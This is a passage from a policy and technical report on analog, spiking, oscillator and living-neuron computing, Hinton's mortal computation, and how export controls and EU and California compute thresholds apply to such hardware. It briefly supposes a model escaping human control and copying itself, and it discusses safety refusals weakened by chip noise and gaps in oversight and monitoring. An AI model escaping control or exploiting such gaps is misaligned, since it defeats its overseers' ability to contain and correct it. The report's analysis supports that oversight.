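That measurement is far harder in living cultures. If each of a CL1's roughly 60 electrodes picked up ten neurons, researchers would record 0.3% of a culture of 200,000. They would usually record none of the neurons in a group of 100 like those in the spiking image classifier, so they would miss the moments when many of the group fired together.

Mapping the tissue's connections would kill it, because the tissue would have to be preserved, thinly sliced and imaged. Even a complete map would leave much unexplained. *Rare Events, Real Signals*, which draws on recordings from mouse visual cortex, notes that anatomical connections alone don't specify how groups of neurons interact across layers.

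Researchers can't repeat a run exactly either, because activity changes the connections. Even a test pulse might change how the culture responds later. Cultures can also change between runs, as the pole-balancing organoids did when they lost their skill after 45 minutes of rest.

Researchers can still run some experiments on causes. Electrodes can stimulate groups of cells, and the Brainoware team used a drug to block changes in synapses throughout an organoid. But these methods are much cruder than patching, which changes only one signal. Researchers also have no untouched copy of the same culture for comparison, so they must use other cultures, which started out different.

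### Hinton's argument for mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the term "mortal computation" for learning that depends on one physical device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his 2022 explanation that such a computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware." An ordinary program is immortal in this sense because another computer can run it after the first one breaks.

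In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) sets out the argument for giving up "immortality", the ability to run the same program on different hardware. People built computers to follow exact instructions, so every machine had to behave identically, which requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. A machine that learns doesn't need exact instructions and could learn to use the quirks of its own circuits. It could then run on very low-power analog hardware, as the brain does, and manufacturers might not have to make every device the same.

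Hinton sees a serious drawback, however. When an analog computer wears out, its replacement can learn from it only by imitating its outputs, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process." Digital copies of a model can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from what the others learned. Developers already train large models in a similar way, with thousands of chips processing different examples and combining their corrections.

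Llama 3's 140 gigabytes of weights contain as many bits as about 66 billion tokens of text. One exchange of weight changes at that precision can therefore carry far more information than a person could say or read in a lifetime, though not all of it is useful knowledge.

The ability of digital systems to share information changed Hinton's view of brain-like AI. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls having always believed that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter, then realizing that digital systems "have this thing that's much better than our brains." The abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* says digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at exchanging information. Hinton also argues that backpropagation scales much better than any learning method yet found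 for analog hardware.

One reply is that analog models don't have to be mortal. Xu and colleagues trained models to find settings where small changes hardly affect the error, by minimizing

error + α × (how steeply the error changes with the settings),

where α sets how much weight the steepness gets. On an optical system, this reduced a measure of the error's sharpest curvature from 746.8 to 1.17. The team reports that models trained this way can move to slightly different devices without losing accuracy. The noise-tolerant language models from Büchel and colleagues are another example, though only in simulation.

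These results make copying more practical, but they don't fully answer Hinton's argument. A model that works on many devices has learned to ignore their differences, while Hinton's proposed energy saving comes from exploiting them. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same tradeoff, in which learning methods can compensate for a device's natural variations but tie the network to that device.

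Another reply is that mortality is a matter of degree. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines any computation that isn't immortal as mortal, which puts an analog chip that engineers could measure in hours in the same category as a brain. In practice, the chip would be much easier to copy. Designs become harder to copy as engineers remove more converters and separately adjustable cells to save energy.

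Copying also matters less for some uses. A hearing aid that adapts to its wearer doesn't need to share what it learned with thousands of others. For large general-purpose models, though, Hinton's argument seems right. Developers would have to give up parallel training and the ability to sell many copies of one model, so a device-bound system would need to use far less energy or data to compete.

### What distillation can transfer

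When nobody can copy the weights, the main alternative is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware* (2019) reports that on simple tasks, a student network could perform about as well as its teachers. The teacher and student can have completely different designs, so a digital student could in principle learn from an analog chip or even a cell culture.

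A student model learns more from a teacher's probabilities than from its answers alone. If the teacher labels an image as 90% likely to be a 7 and 9% likely to be a 1, the student also learns that this particular 7 looks somewhat like a 1. An analog language model could provide such probabilities, but a culture produces only noisy spikes. Researchers would have to repeat each input many times to estimate the probabilities, and the culture might change in the meantime.

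Distillation transfers only the behavior that the chosen inputs bring out. If a teacher does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, there is a 37% chance that a million random prompts won't trigger it. The student would then look safer than the teacher. A student could also miss how the teacher learns, because a record of a culture's past responses doesn't show how it would adapt to a new task.

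The student may also reach the same answers in a different way from the teacher. One network might recognize a wolf from its shape and another from the snow behind it, and they would agree on every photograph of a wolf in snow. An explanation of the student based on its weights would therefore be only a hypothesis about the teacher. Researchers could test it by using the student to predict how the teacher would respond to unusual inputs, then checking those predictions.

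### Harder to steal, harder to check

A thief with access to Llama 3's weights could copy all 140 gigabytes in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. To steal a device-bound model, the thief would have to take the device. The model also couldn't copy itself to other servers, so if it escaped human control, it couldn't run as thousands of copies at once. Destroying the device would destroy the model, because there would be no backups.

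This protection has limits. Anyone who can send a device-bound model enough questions could distill much of its behavior into a digital model, which would be easy to copy. The device-bound model could also do harm over an internet connection while staying on its original hardware.

The same properties make safety work more difficult. If a test takes one second, a million tests take nearly 12 days on a single device, but about 17 minutes on a thousand digital copies. If the device keeps learning, the model may have changed by the end of those 12 days. Developers couldn't restore an earlier version after a harmful update, and investigators couldn't replay an accident to find its cause. The owner might also hesitate to shut down a valuable system that nobody could rebuild.

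When a model is trained digitally and then run on analog chips, its weights still exist as a file. Someone could steal that file, but developers can also use it to restore and study the model. However, each chip runs a slightly different version. Noise can weaken a model's refusals, as it did for one unadapted model in Büchel and colleagues' simulations, so developers would need to test safety on the chips themselves. Testing only a few might not be enough. If one chip in a hundred had lost an important safety behavior, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

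## Export rules that measure digital arithmetic

The United States limits exports of AI chips according to how much digital arithmetic they can do. The measure suits GPUs, but it gives ambiguous results for analog and spiking chips and no result for oscillator circuits. This has had little practical effect so far, because none of these chips can do the work of the GPUs the rules restrict.

### How the formula works

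The limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's export-control agency maintains. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the entry as it stood that February. It covers circuits "having one or more digital processing units" with a high enough total processing performance, or TPP:

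TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the length of the longer number being multiplied.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. In the rule's example, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, because 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion per second at 16 bits also reaches it, so a manufacturer can't avoid the threshold by quoting a different precision. The calculation uses the highest speed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. By the figures given earlier, Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 40,000.

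Smaller chips can also need a license if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The rules use this measure to define two tiers.

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower |

The bureau added density in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). If a designer split an 800-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600 but still have a density of 6, so all three would stay in the upper tier. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers don't design or market them for data centers.

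A note to the entry lists the kinds of circuits it covers, including GPUs, neural processors and "in-memory processors." Some in-memory processors are analog and others are entirely digital, so it is unclear from the note whether an analog array counts as a digital processing unit.

### Applying it to four kinds of chip

| Chip | TPP | Why |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | About 1,600 | It multiplies ordinary binary numbers |
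| Analog chip, 200 TOPS with 8-bit inputs | Near 0, 1,600 or 6,400 | The answer depends on what counts as a processing unit and as an operation |
| Loihi 2 | 0, 5 or 139 | Adding a weight may not count as multiplying |
| Oscillator chip | None | It has no multiply-accumulates or bit length |

NorthPole is easy to classify. DeBole and colleagues' 288-card system performs 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or about 400 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of about 1,600. IBM lists the chip's area as 800 square millimeters, so its density is about 2, which is too low for either tier at this TPP.

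NorthPole's TPP is 1/25 of the B200's, but TPP ignores memory speed, which is NorthPole's main advantage. A regulator who relied on TPP would therefore underestimate how useful chips of this kind are for running language models.

The wording can be read in two ways for analog chips. The narrow reading counts only the digital circuits around the arrays, which do few of the multiplications, so the TPP is close to zero. The broad reading could also count the arrays. Almost any analog chip contains some digital processor, and once that processor brings the chip within the entry, the formula adds up performance "over all processing units." If that includes the arrays, a chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs has a TPP of 1,600. EnCharge's EN100 would be one example if its rating assumes 8 bits.

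Even under the broad reading, the same chip could be far below the main threshold or well above it, depending on which operation the regulator counts. Some analog chips feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time and combine the eight partial results digitally. Counting each step as a separate operation raises the rate from 200 to 1,600 trillion per second. Each step's input is only one bit long, but if the cells store 4-bit weights, the longer number has 4 bits and the TPP is 6,400.

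A spiking chip adds a weight when a spike arrives, so under a strict reading of the rule it performs no multiplications and has a TPP of zero. Under a looser reading, the spike is a one-bit number that the chip multiplies by an 8-bit weight. Hala Point processes 380 trillion synapses per second across 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, which gives each chip a TPP of about 5 on the looser reading. Intel's higher speed figure for conventional neural networks gives a TPP of 139 per chip, although the rule would exclude any part of that speed that came from skipping zeros.

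Loihi 2 is far below the thresholds under all three answers, so the ambiguity doesn't matter yet. It would matter for a spiking chip 1,000 times as fast, whose TPP would be either zero or about 5,300.

An oscillator chip has no multiply-accumulates to count. A regulator could instead count how many a digital computer would need to simulate the chip, but that number would depend on the simulation and wouldn't describe anything the chip does. Simulating the largest version of Un-0 takes more than 500 million multiply-accumulates per time step. If a chip with as many oscillators finished an image in 10 microseconds and the simulation used 100 steps at 8 bits, the equivalent TPP would be about 80,000, twice the B200's. With ten steps, it would be about 8,000. If the chip had a digital decoder like Un-0's, the decoder's TPP could be calculated in the usual way, but it would probably be small.

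### Chips from older factories

The area used to calculate performance density includes only logic chips with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar one, the channel usually stands up like a fin, which lets the transistor control the current from several sides. Manufacturers generally adopted this design with the 16- and 14-nanometer generations.

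A chip from an older, planar process therefore has no area to divide by, so its density is undefined. The most sensible interpretation is that only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applies to it, not the density tests. Under that interpretation, a planar chip with a TPP of 4,700 would fall outside the entry, while a modern 800-square-millimeter data-center chip with the same TPP has a density of 5.9 and falls in the lower tier.

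This exemption is fairly harmless for digital chips, because older processes make it hard to reach a high TPP. But analog designs depend less on small transistors. The oscillator chips in Wang's comparison were made on 65- and 28-nanometer processes, which are normally planar. If an analog chip from an older factory became competitive, the density test would not cover it.

Adding a small modern part could instead bring a package under the controls. Suppose a package combines 600 square millimeters of planar analog arrays with a 100-square-millimeter digital controller from a modern factory. If the arrays count and the total TPP is 2,000, the density is 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20, because the formula counts only the controller's area. The package would be in the upper tier, even though the controller did almost none of the multiplying. With a planar controller, the package would be outside the entry.

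The rules also require chip factories to presume that a logic chip belongs in the upper tier if it comes from the 16/14-nanometer generation or below or has non-planar transistors. A factory can overcome the presumption with, for example, a datasheet from an approved designer or, under certain conditions, a transistor count below 30 billion. The presumption doesn't apply to chips made on older planar processes.

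A chip that falls outside 3A090 may still need a license under another entry, and separate rules restrict sales to particular companies and for military uses.

### The 2022 rule named analog chips

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), had a separate clause for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units. It multiplied their TOPS by 8 regardless of precision, so an analog chip would reach 4,800 at 600 TOPS. Another clause added together the totals for a chip's analog and digital parts. The technical notes also listed spiking units, artificial neurons, photonics and memristors (resistive memory devices that can store analog weights).

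That text avoided the question of whether an analog array was digital, but its method of counting operations was confusing. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. A neuron with 1,000 incoming signals and 1,000 weights therefore had 2,000 inputs and performed 3,999 operations per update. By the datasheet convention, the same work is 1,000 multiply-accumulates, or 2,000 operations. The method also required an output that updated at distinct moments, so it still gave no clear number for oscillators, whose phases change continuously.

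The 2022 entry would probably have missed most analog chips anyway. It applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, excluding transfers to and from working memory. EnCharge's card plugs into an M.2 slot, which carries no more than about 16 gigabytes per second. Chips that store a model's weights in their own arrays often need less communication than GPUs, at least when the whole model fits.

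In October 2023 the bureau replaced the 2022 limits with ones based on TPP. Companies had complained that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and worked with a technical advisory committee on a simpler one. It also wanted to cover more GPUs, because it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. The new entry dropped the communication requirement.

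The bureau doesn't mention analog chips in its replies to those complaints or its explanation of the new formula. It may have dropped the reference to them as a side effect of simplifying the text, rather than because it decided to exempt them.

Restoring the flat 8-bit rule would be an easy way to cover analog arrays, but it wouldn't help with oscillators. A test of output, such as how many tokens per second a chip generates with a standard model at a set accuracy, could apply to any chip that can run the model. But the result would depend on the software, and a manufacturer that wanted a low score could submit poorly optimized software. TPP is much easier to check because it requires only a few numbers from a datasheet.

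### The rules in 2026

Two rules in 2026 changed who can use restricted chips, and both concern conventional AI hardware. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the review of some exports to China. Officials now consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming they will deny them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

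The second rule, which took effect on November 19, covers remote access. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license for restricted chips even at their offices abroad, as Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in guidance in May 2026. But they could still rent the same chips from a data center in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing to such companies. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

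"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 300 B200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Data centers that were already providing this much computing have 90 days to obtain a license to continue.

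The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-based companies. It also gives some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption that their chips are in the upper tier. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set a worldwide license requirement that the government never enforced.

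The remote-access rule has the same gap as 3A090, because it applies to chips in that entry and to computers and other products that contain them or match their performance. About 7,500 NorthPole chips would add up to 12 million TPP, and by DeBole and colleagues' figures they could run 17 copies of a 120-billion-weight model. But a data center that used only NorthPole for AI would contain no restricted AI chips, so the new license requirement would not apply to it. The gap is theoretical for now, since NorthPole is a research prototype and nobody rents out that many.

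### Do the controls push China toward these chips?

Chinese developers have good reasons to want alternatives to GPUs. The 2022 rule restricted equipment and services for making advanced chips, but an analog or spiking chip might suit the older factories China already has. Entry 3A090 also restricts high-bandwidth memory, which data-center GPUs depend on. A chip that stores all its weights in its own arrays may not need that memory.

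Some people who commented on the 2022 rule expected this kind of response. One predicted that China would face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI and might explore every viable way to do so. Another said the controls had already given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market, and said it had tried to restrict key items that China could not yet make. These comments concern chips and suppliers in general, so they suggest that the incentive exists but don't show that money or researchers have moved to analog or neuromorphic hardware.

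China's research in the field is strong, as the analog chips from Peking University and Anatrix and the Darwin Monkey neuromorphic computer show. But IBM, Intel, EnCharge, Mythic and Unconventional AI are doing similar work, and none of them needs to get around US export controls. Reducing energy use and data movement is reason enough to study these chips. Better evidence that the controls are driving China's work would be funding or research output in the field rising faster in China after October 2022 than in countries the controls don't affect.

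SpikingBrain suggests that a more immediate response to export rules is to use domestic versions of the usual hardware. Its developers trained a large model on Chinese-made GPUs.

The Chinese chips' limited performance is another reason to doubt that they offer a way around the controls soon. The Peking University and Anatrix chips may be useful for their own tasks, which involve very small networks, but neither comes close to running a large language model, let alone training one. Analog hardware is especially weak at training, which is one of the main uses the US government wants to restrict.

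The January policy probably weakens the incentive, because a Chinese company that can get a license for H200s has less need to take a risk on an unfamiliar chip. The November rule strengthens it by making GPUs abroad harder to rent. In both cases, Chinese-made GPUs are the more obvious substitute, since they can run existing models with far fewer changes.

If a Chinese analog chip became competitive, rewriting 3A090 would do little to stop China from using it. The entry controls exports of chips that fall under US jurisdiction, and a Chinese company could design the chip, make it in an older domestic factory and sell it at home without exporting anything. A better definition would mainly affect American companies such as EnCharge and Mythic, by clarifying which future products they could sell to China without a license.

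## Training thresholds, monitoring and rules for living tissue

Export controls limit who can buy chips. Other laws place duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. Both are forms of compute governance, the regulation or monitoring of AI through the chips and computation it needs. Unusual hardware would make operations harder to count, but a system that could learn from far less data would be a bigger problem for compute governance, even if it ran on GPUs. Living neurons fall almost entirely outside these laws and are instead subject to rules on tissue, consent and research ethics.

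### Why governments can regulate computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is a practical target for AI regulation. Large amounts of it are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. It is excludable, because a chip's owner can refuse to let others use it, while anyone with a copy of some data or an algorithm can copy it again. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and only ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make them.

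The table gives my rough assessment of how well each reason would apply to other hardware.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital spiking chips | Less, if they save much power | Yes | Partly | Few makers so far |
| Analog chips | Less, if they save much power | Yes | Depends on the definition | Less, since older factories can make them |
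| Oscillator circuits | Unknown until someone builds a large one | Yes | No | Less, for the same reason |
| Living neurons | Yes, at large scale | The equipment, but not the cells | No | Few sellers, but many laboratories can grow cells |

Power use is the easiest of these to quantify. An H100 in the cluster above, running at 40% of its peak speed, does about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore use about 90 gigawatt-hours, or 41 megawatts for 90 days. If new hardware reduced the whole site's power 100-fold, the run would need only 0.4 megawatts, about as much as a few hundred American homes. That load would be very hard to distinguish from the electricity use of ordinary businesses.

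A 100-fold improvement in the chips alone would have a much smaller effect. If AI chips accounted for 58% of the site's power, as they did when Google measured its Gemini assistant, the total would fall from 41 megawatts to about 18. The richest developers would probably spend the savings on larger training runs, so their sites would stay easy to find. A smaller group would be harder to find if it used efficient hardware to build what only the leaders could build a few years earlier.

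Efficient hardware would also make power readings harder to interpret. A regulator who saw a site drawing 41 megawatts couldn't tell whether it would need 90 days or less than one day to complete 10²⁶ operations. Power readings have never been a complete test. Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centers contain general-purpose hardware, that some operators could hide a site underground, and that finding a data center doesn't reveal what is running on it.

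Analog and spiking chips remain excludable because, like GPUs, they are physical objects that only one user can control at a time. Excludability might even improve for a model trained on one analog device, because a thief would have to take the device itself. Living neurons are the exception because a laboratory with a vial of stem cells can grow more of them, which it can't do with GPUs.

The supply chain is probably the weakest point. Sastry and colleagues argue in a footnote that neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for inference and will probably still depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. That is true, but only the most advanced factories are a bottleneck, and some analog designs work well on much older processes that many factories can run. For now, the technology's immaturity limits supply instead. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal,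 2026) describes small production runs and high engineering costs for neuromorphic chips.

### What the EU and California count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission's *Article 51*). Its developer must then notify the Commission and manage what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers, which computers store as a whole number multiplied by a power of a fixed base.

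California's law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

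| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Unit | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
| Capable models below it | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |
| Who can change it | The Commission | The legislature |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force, with a first review due by January 1, 2027 |

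Both laws have survived recent political changes. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The US government revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which removed the federal threshold. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. However, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes frameworks similar to California's in New York and Illinois.

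The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to count. Developers can start from the hardware, with

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. Or they can start from the model and use the same rule of thumb as Patel and Singh,

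C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and wants all operations counted equally, whatever their floating-point precision.

### Counting operations that aren't digital

An analog array multiplies voltages by conductances, which are neither integers nor floating-point numbers. Under a literal reading of both laws, those multiplications would count as zero operations. But the formula based on the model would give the same total as on a GPU, because it depends only on the number of weights and tokens. The Commission would probably insist on that formula, since its general rule is to include all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. A developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue for the literal reading.

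Operations in physics-aware training would be harder to count, because a physical device runs the forward pass and a digital computer calculates only the corrections. The forward pass takes two of the six operations per weight for each token, so excluding it would reduce the count by a third. A run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations would then count as about 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

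A spiking chip adds whole-number weights. California counts integer operations, but the EU definition covers only floating-point ones, and the Commission's instruction about precision doesn't clearly extend it to integers. Spiking would also change the number of operations. If 20% of a layer's neurons fire at each of four steps, the chip does 0.8 additions for every multiply-accumulate in an ordinary layer. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the spiking layer's forward pass would count for 40% as much. Surrogate-gradient training would offset this, because it has to send the error back through all four steps.

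The AI Act counts computing that improves a model "prior to deployment," so it might not count anything a chip learns after its owner starts using it. California also counts later changes, but only those the developer makes.

The European Commission also doesn't require developers to count the computing used to train a teacher model for distillation. If a developer trained a large analog model and then distilled it into a digital one, the digital model's total could leave out most of the computing that made it capable. This gap already exists for ordinary models, but it would matter more if distillation became the main way to copy what an analog device had learned.

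An oscillator circuit that learned by settling into a stable state, or a culture of neurons, would perform no operations that either law could count. This does not affect any large model today. Developers trained SpikingBrain on GPUs and Un-0 in a digital simulation, so the training operations for both can be counted in the usual way.

### The same ability from a hundredth of the operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, this takes

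6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is above both thresholds. Now suppose that someone discovers a learning rule that gives a model of the same size the same abilities from 500 billion tokens.

| | Ordinary learner | Data-efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 500 billion |
| Operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes, 30 times | No, less than a third of it |
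| Above California's threshold? | Yes, 3 times | No, 3% of it |
| H100s needed to finish in 88 days | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Approximate power | 128 megawatts | 1.3 megawatts |

The second model would be as useful and as dangerous as the first, but its developer would not have to notify the Commission on the basis of computing power and would have no obligations under SB 53. The example assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak, so it needs no special hardware, and every operation can be counted under both laws.

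The EU can cover this case because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities match those of models above it. The Commission can also amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency." California has neither power. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who the bill covers with annual recommendations to the legislature.

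Lowering the thresholds 100-fold would cover the data-efficient model, but also many others. The Commission's annex lists eight real models with 600 million to 3.8 billion weights, and six of them took more than 10²³ operations to train. A threshold at that level would classify small, ordinary models as a systemic risk.

Sastry and colleagues partly defend thresholds. They argue that efficiency gains reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but that the most capable models will still come from whoever uses the most computing power, as long as adding more keeps improving models. A company with 100,000 H100s could use the new learning rule too, and its next model would be above both thresholds. The laws would therefore still cover the leaders, but would miss followers with models as capable as those that now worry regulators.

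Cheaper inference would cause a similar problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore the computing a model uses after training. It suggests that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model could make many attempts at each problem or reason for longer. Doing this for every answer is expensive today, but chips that made inference far cheaper would make it a more practical way to get strong performance from a model below the threshold.

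### Alternatives to counting operations

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of measuring how much computing went into it. This works for any hardware, and the EU's power to designate models already depends on it. The main objection is that nobody can test a model before it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds are valuable partly because they can trigger an audit before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests can also miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Testing is harder on unusual hardware because each analog chip runs a slightly different version of a model, and a chip that keeps learning may gain an ability after it passes.

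A second proposal is to convert all computing into equivalent operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute," which adjusts a model's total for better algorithms. The data-efficient learner above would have an effective total of 100 × 3 × 10²⁴, or 3 × 10²⁶, so both laws would cover it again. But finding that factor of 100 requires working out how much computing an ordinary model would need for the same performance. Effective compute is therefore a capability test expressed in operations, and it also comes too late. An equivalent number for an oscillator circuit would be as arbitrary in a training law as in an export rule.

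Kashif and colleagues propose measuring energy per inference on a standard task. They cite 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognize a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU. This is a good way to compare efficiency, but it reveals little about danger, because recognizing digits 4,000 times more efficiently doesn't make a chip capable of anything else. They also cite NorthPole as an example of computing that thresholds would miss, but it is a poor example because it does ordinary low-precision arithmetic that anyone can count, and it runs models that developers have already trained.

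Their other measure seems more useful. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule changes a synapse. The weight-change ratio is

flagged weights ÷ all weights,

sampled at regular intervals. If a chip with a million synapses usually changes 1,000 of them in an hour, its ratio is 0.1%. A jump to 5% would tell the operator that the chip was learning something new or that someone was tampering with it, without revealing the weights. It wouldn't show what the chip had learned, however. In the refusal example earlier, 2% errors in just two weights reversed a decision, and a change that small would hardly move the ratio.

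Governments could also require companies to report large installations of new hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which could include other kinds of chips. Deciding what counts as large would be difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the limits in proposed international agreements, and one of them would regulate any cluster as powerful as 16 H100s. There is no agreed way to convert that limit into a number of oscillators. Kashif and colleagues warn that certification costs in each country could leave buyers with fewer suppliers and higher prices, and the companies affected would mostly be small. Researchers have also done little of the groundwork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a broad assessment of how governments could monitor chips, doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic or optical hardware.

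The last option is to regulate developers rather than models. California partly does this, because its strictest duties apply only to companies that pass the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. If size or research spending alone triggered the duties, a large developer couldn't escape them by changing its hardware, but a startup or university that discovered a much better learning rule could still fall outside them. Unconventional AI, for example, has no product to sell, so a revenue test would probably miss it.

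Each alternative lacks some advantage of operation counts. California's technology department has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them, and whether outsiders can check it. Operation counts do well on all three for GPUs, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats useful thresholds as a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure. The most sensible approach is probably to keep the count as a first filter and add a power like the EU's to designate capable models that fall below it. Adding analog and integer operations to the definitions would also be easy, but it would solve only the smaller problem.

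### How much time regulators have

New hardware takes a long time to reach data centers, so regulators could reasonably wait before writing detailed rules for it. Rules written now might also be designed for the wrong device. Factory orders, funding and published results would probably reveal a large analog or spiking training system years ahead. Both laws also have procedures for revising their thresholds.

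That argument doesn't apply to a better learning rule, which could spread within months on existing GPUs. California's yearly review might come too late, and the legislature would still have to act on its recommendations. The power to designate individual models matters most in this case, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which technology will produce them.

Living neurons leave more time than either. Thomas Hartung, a biocomputing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that a system that really learns might need several years of training, as people do (Spichak, 2026, in *Biocomputing*). The urgent questions about living neurons have little to do with dangerous abilities.

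### What donors agree to

Stem cells made from one donor's skin or blood can multiply almost without limit. A company could in principle use them to supply thousands of machines, though the donor might have expected the sample to help medical research.

Existing law protects donors mainly when someone takes the sample. In the United States, federal research rules generally require consent forms to mention any possible commercial profit, but the rules usually don't cover samples that researchers can't trace to a person. Britain's Human Tissue Act of 2004 doesn't treat material created outside the body as human tissue, so it normally doesn't cover an organoid, though it may cover the original sample.

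Donors also have little claim to what others make from their cells. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court ruled that a patient did not own cells that doctors had removed and turned into a patented cell line. It also ruled that the doctors should have told him about their research and financial interests.

Spichak lists consent, ownership and patents among the concerns that biocomputing shares with other organoid research. Consent is a bigger concern for computing, because renting out neurons or teaching them to play Doom is very different from finding a cure. Some donors would object, and withdrawing consent is hard once a cell line has spread to other laboratories. The cells also carry the donor's genome, which could identify the donor or reveal a disease risk.

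The consent problem is fairly easy to fix. One donor can supply many cultures, so a company needs very few donors and could ask each one specifically about computing, commercial use and remote access. Asking them would cost far less than the equipment. Older cell lines with vaguer consent are harder to deal with, but companies could avoid them.

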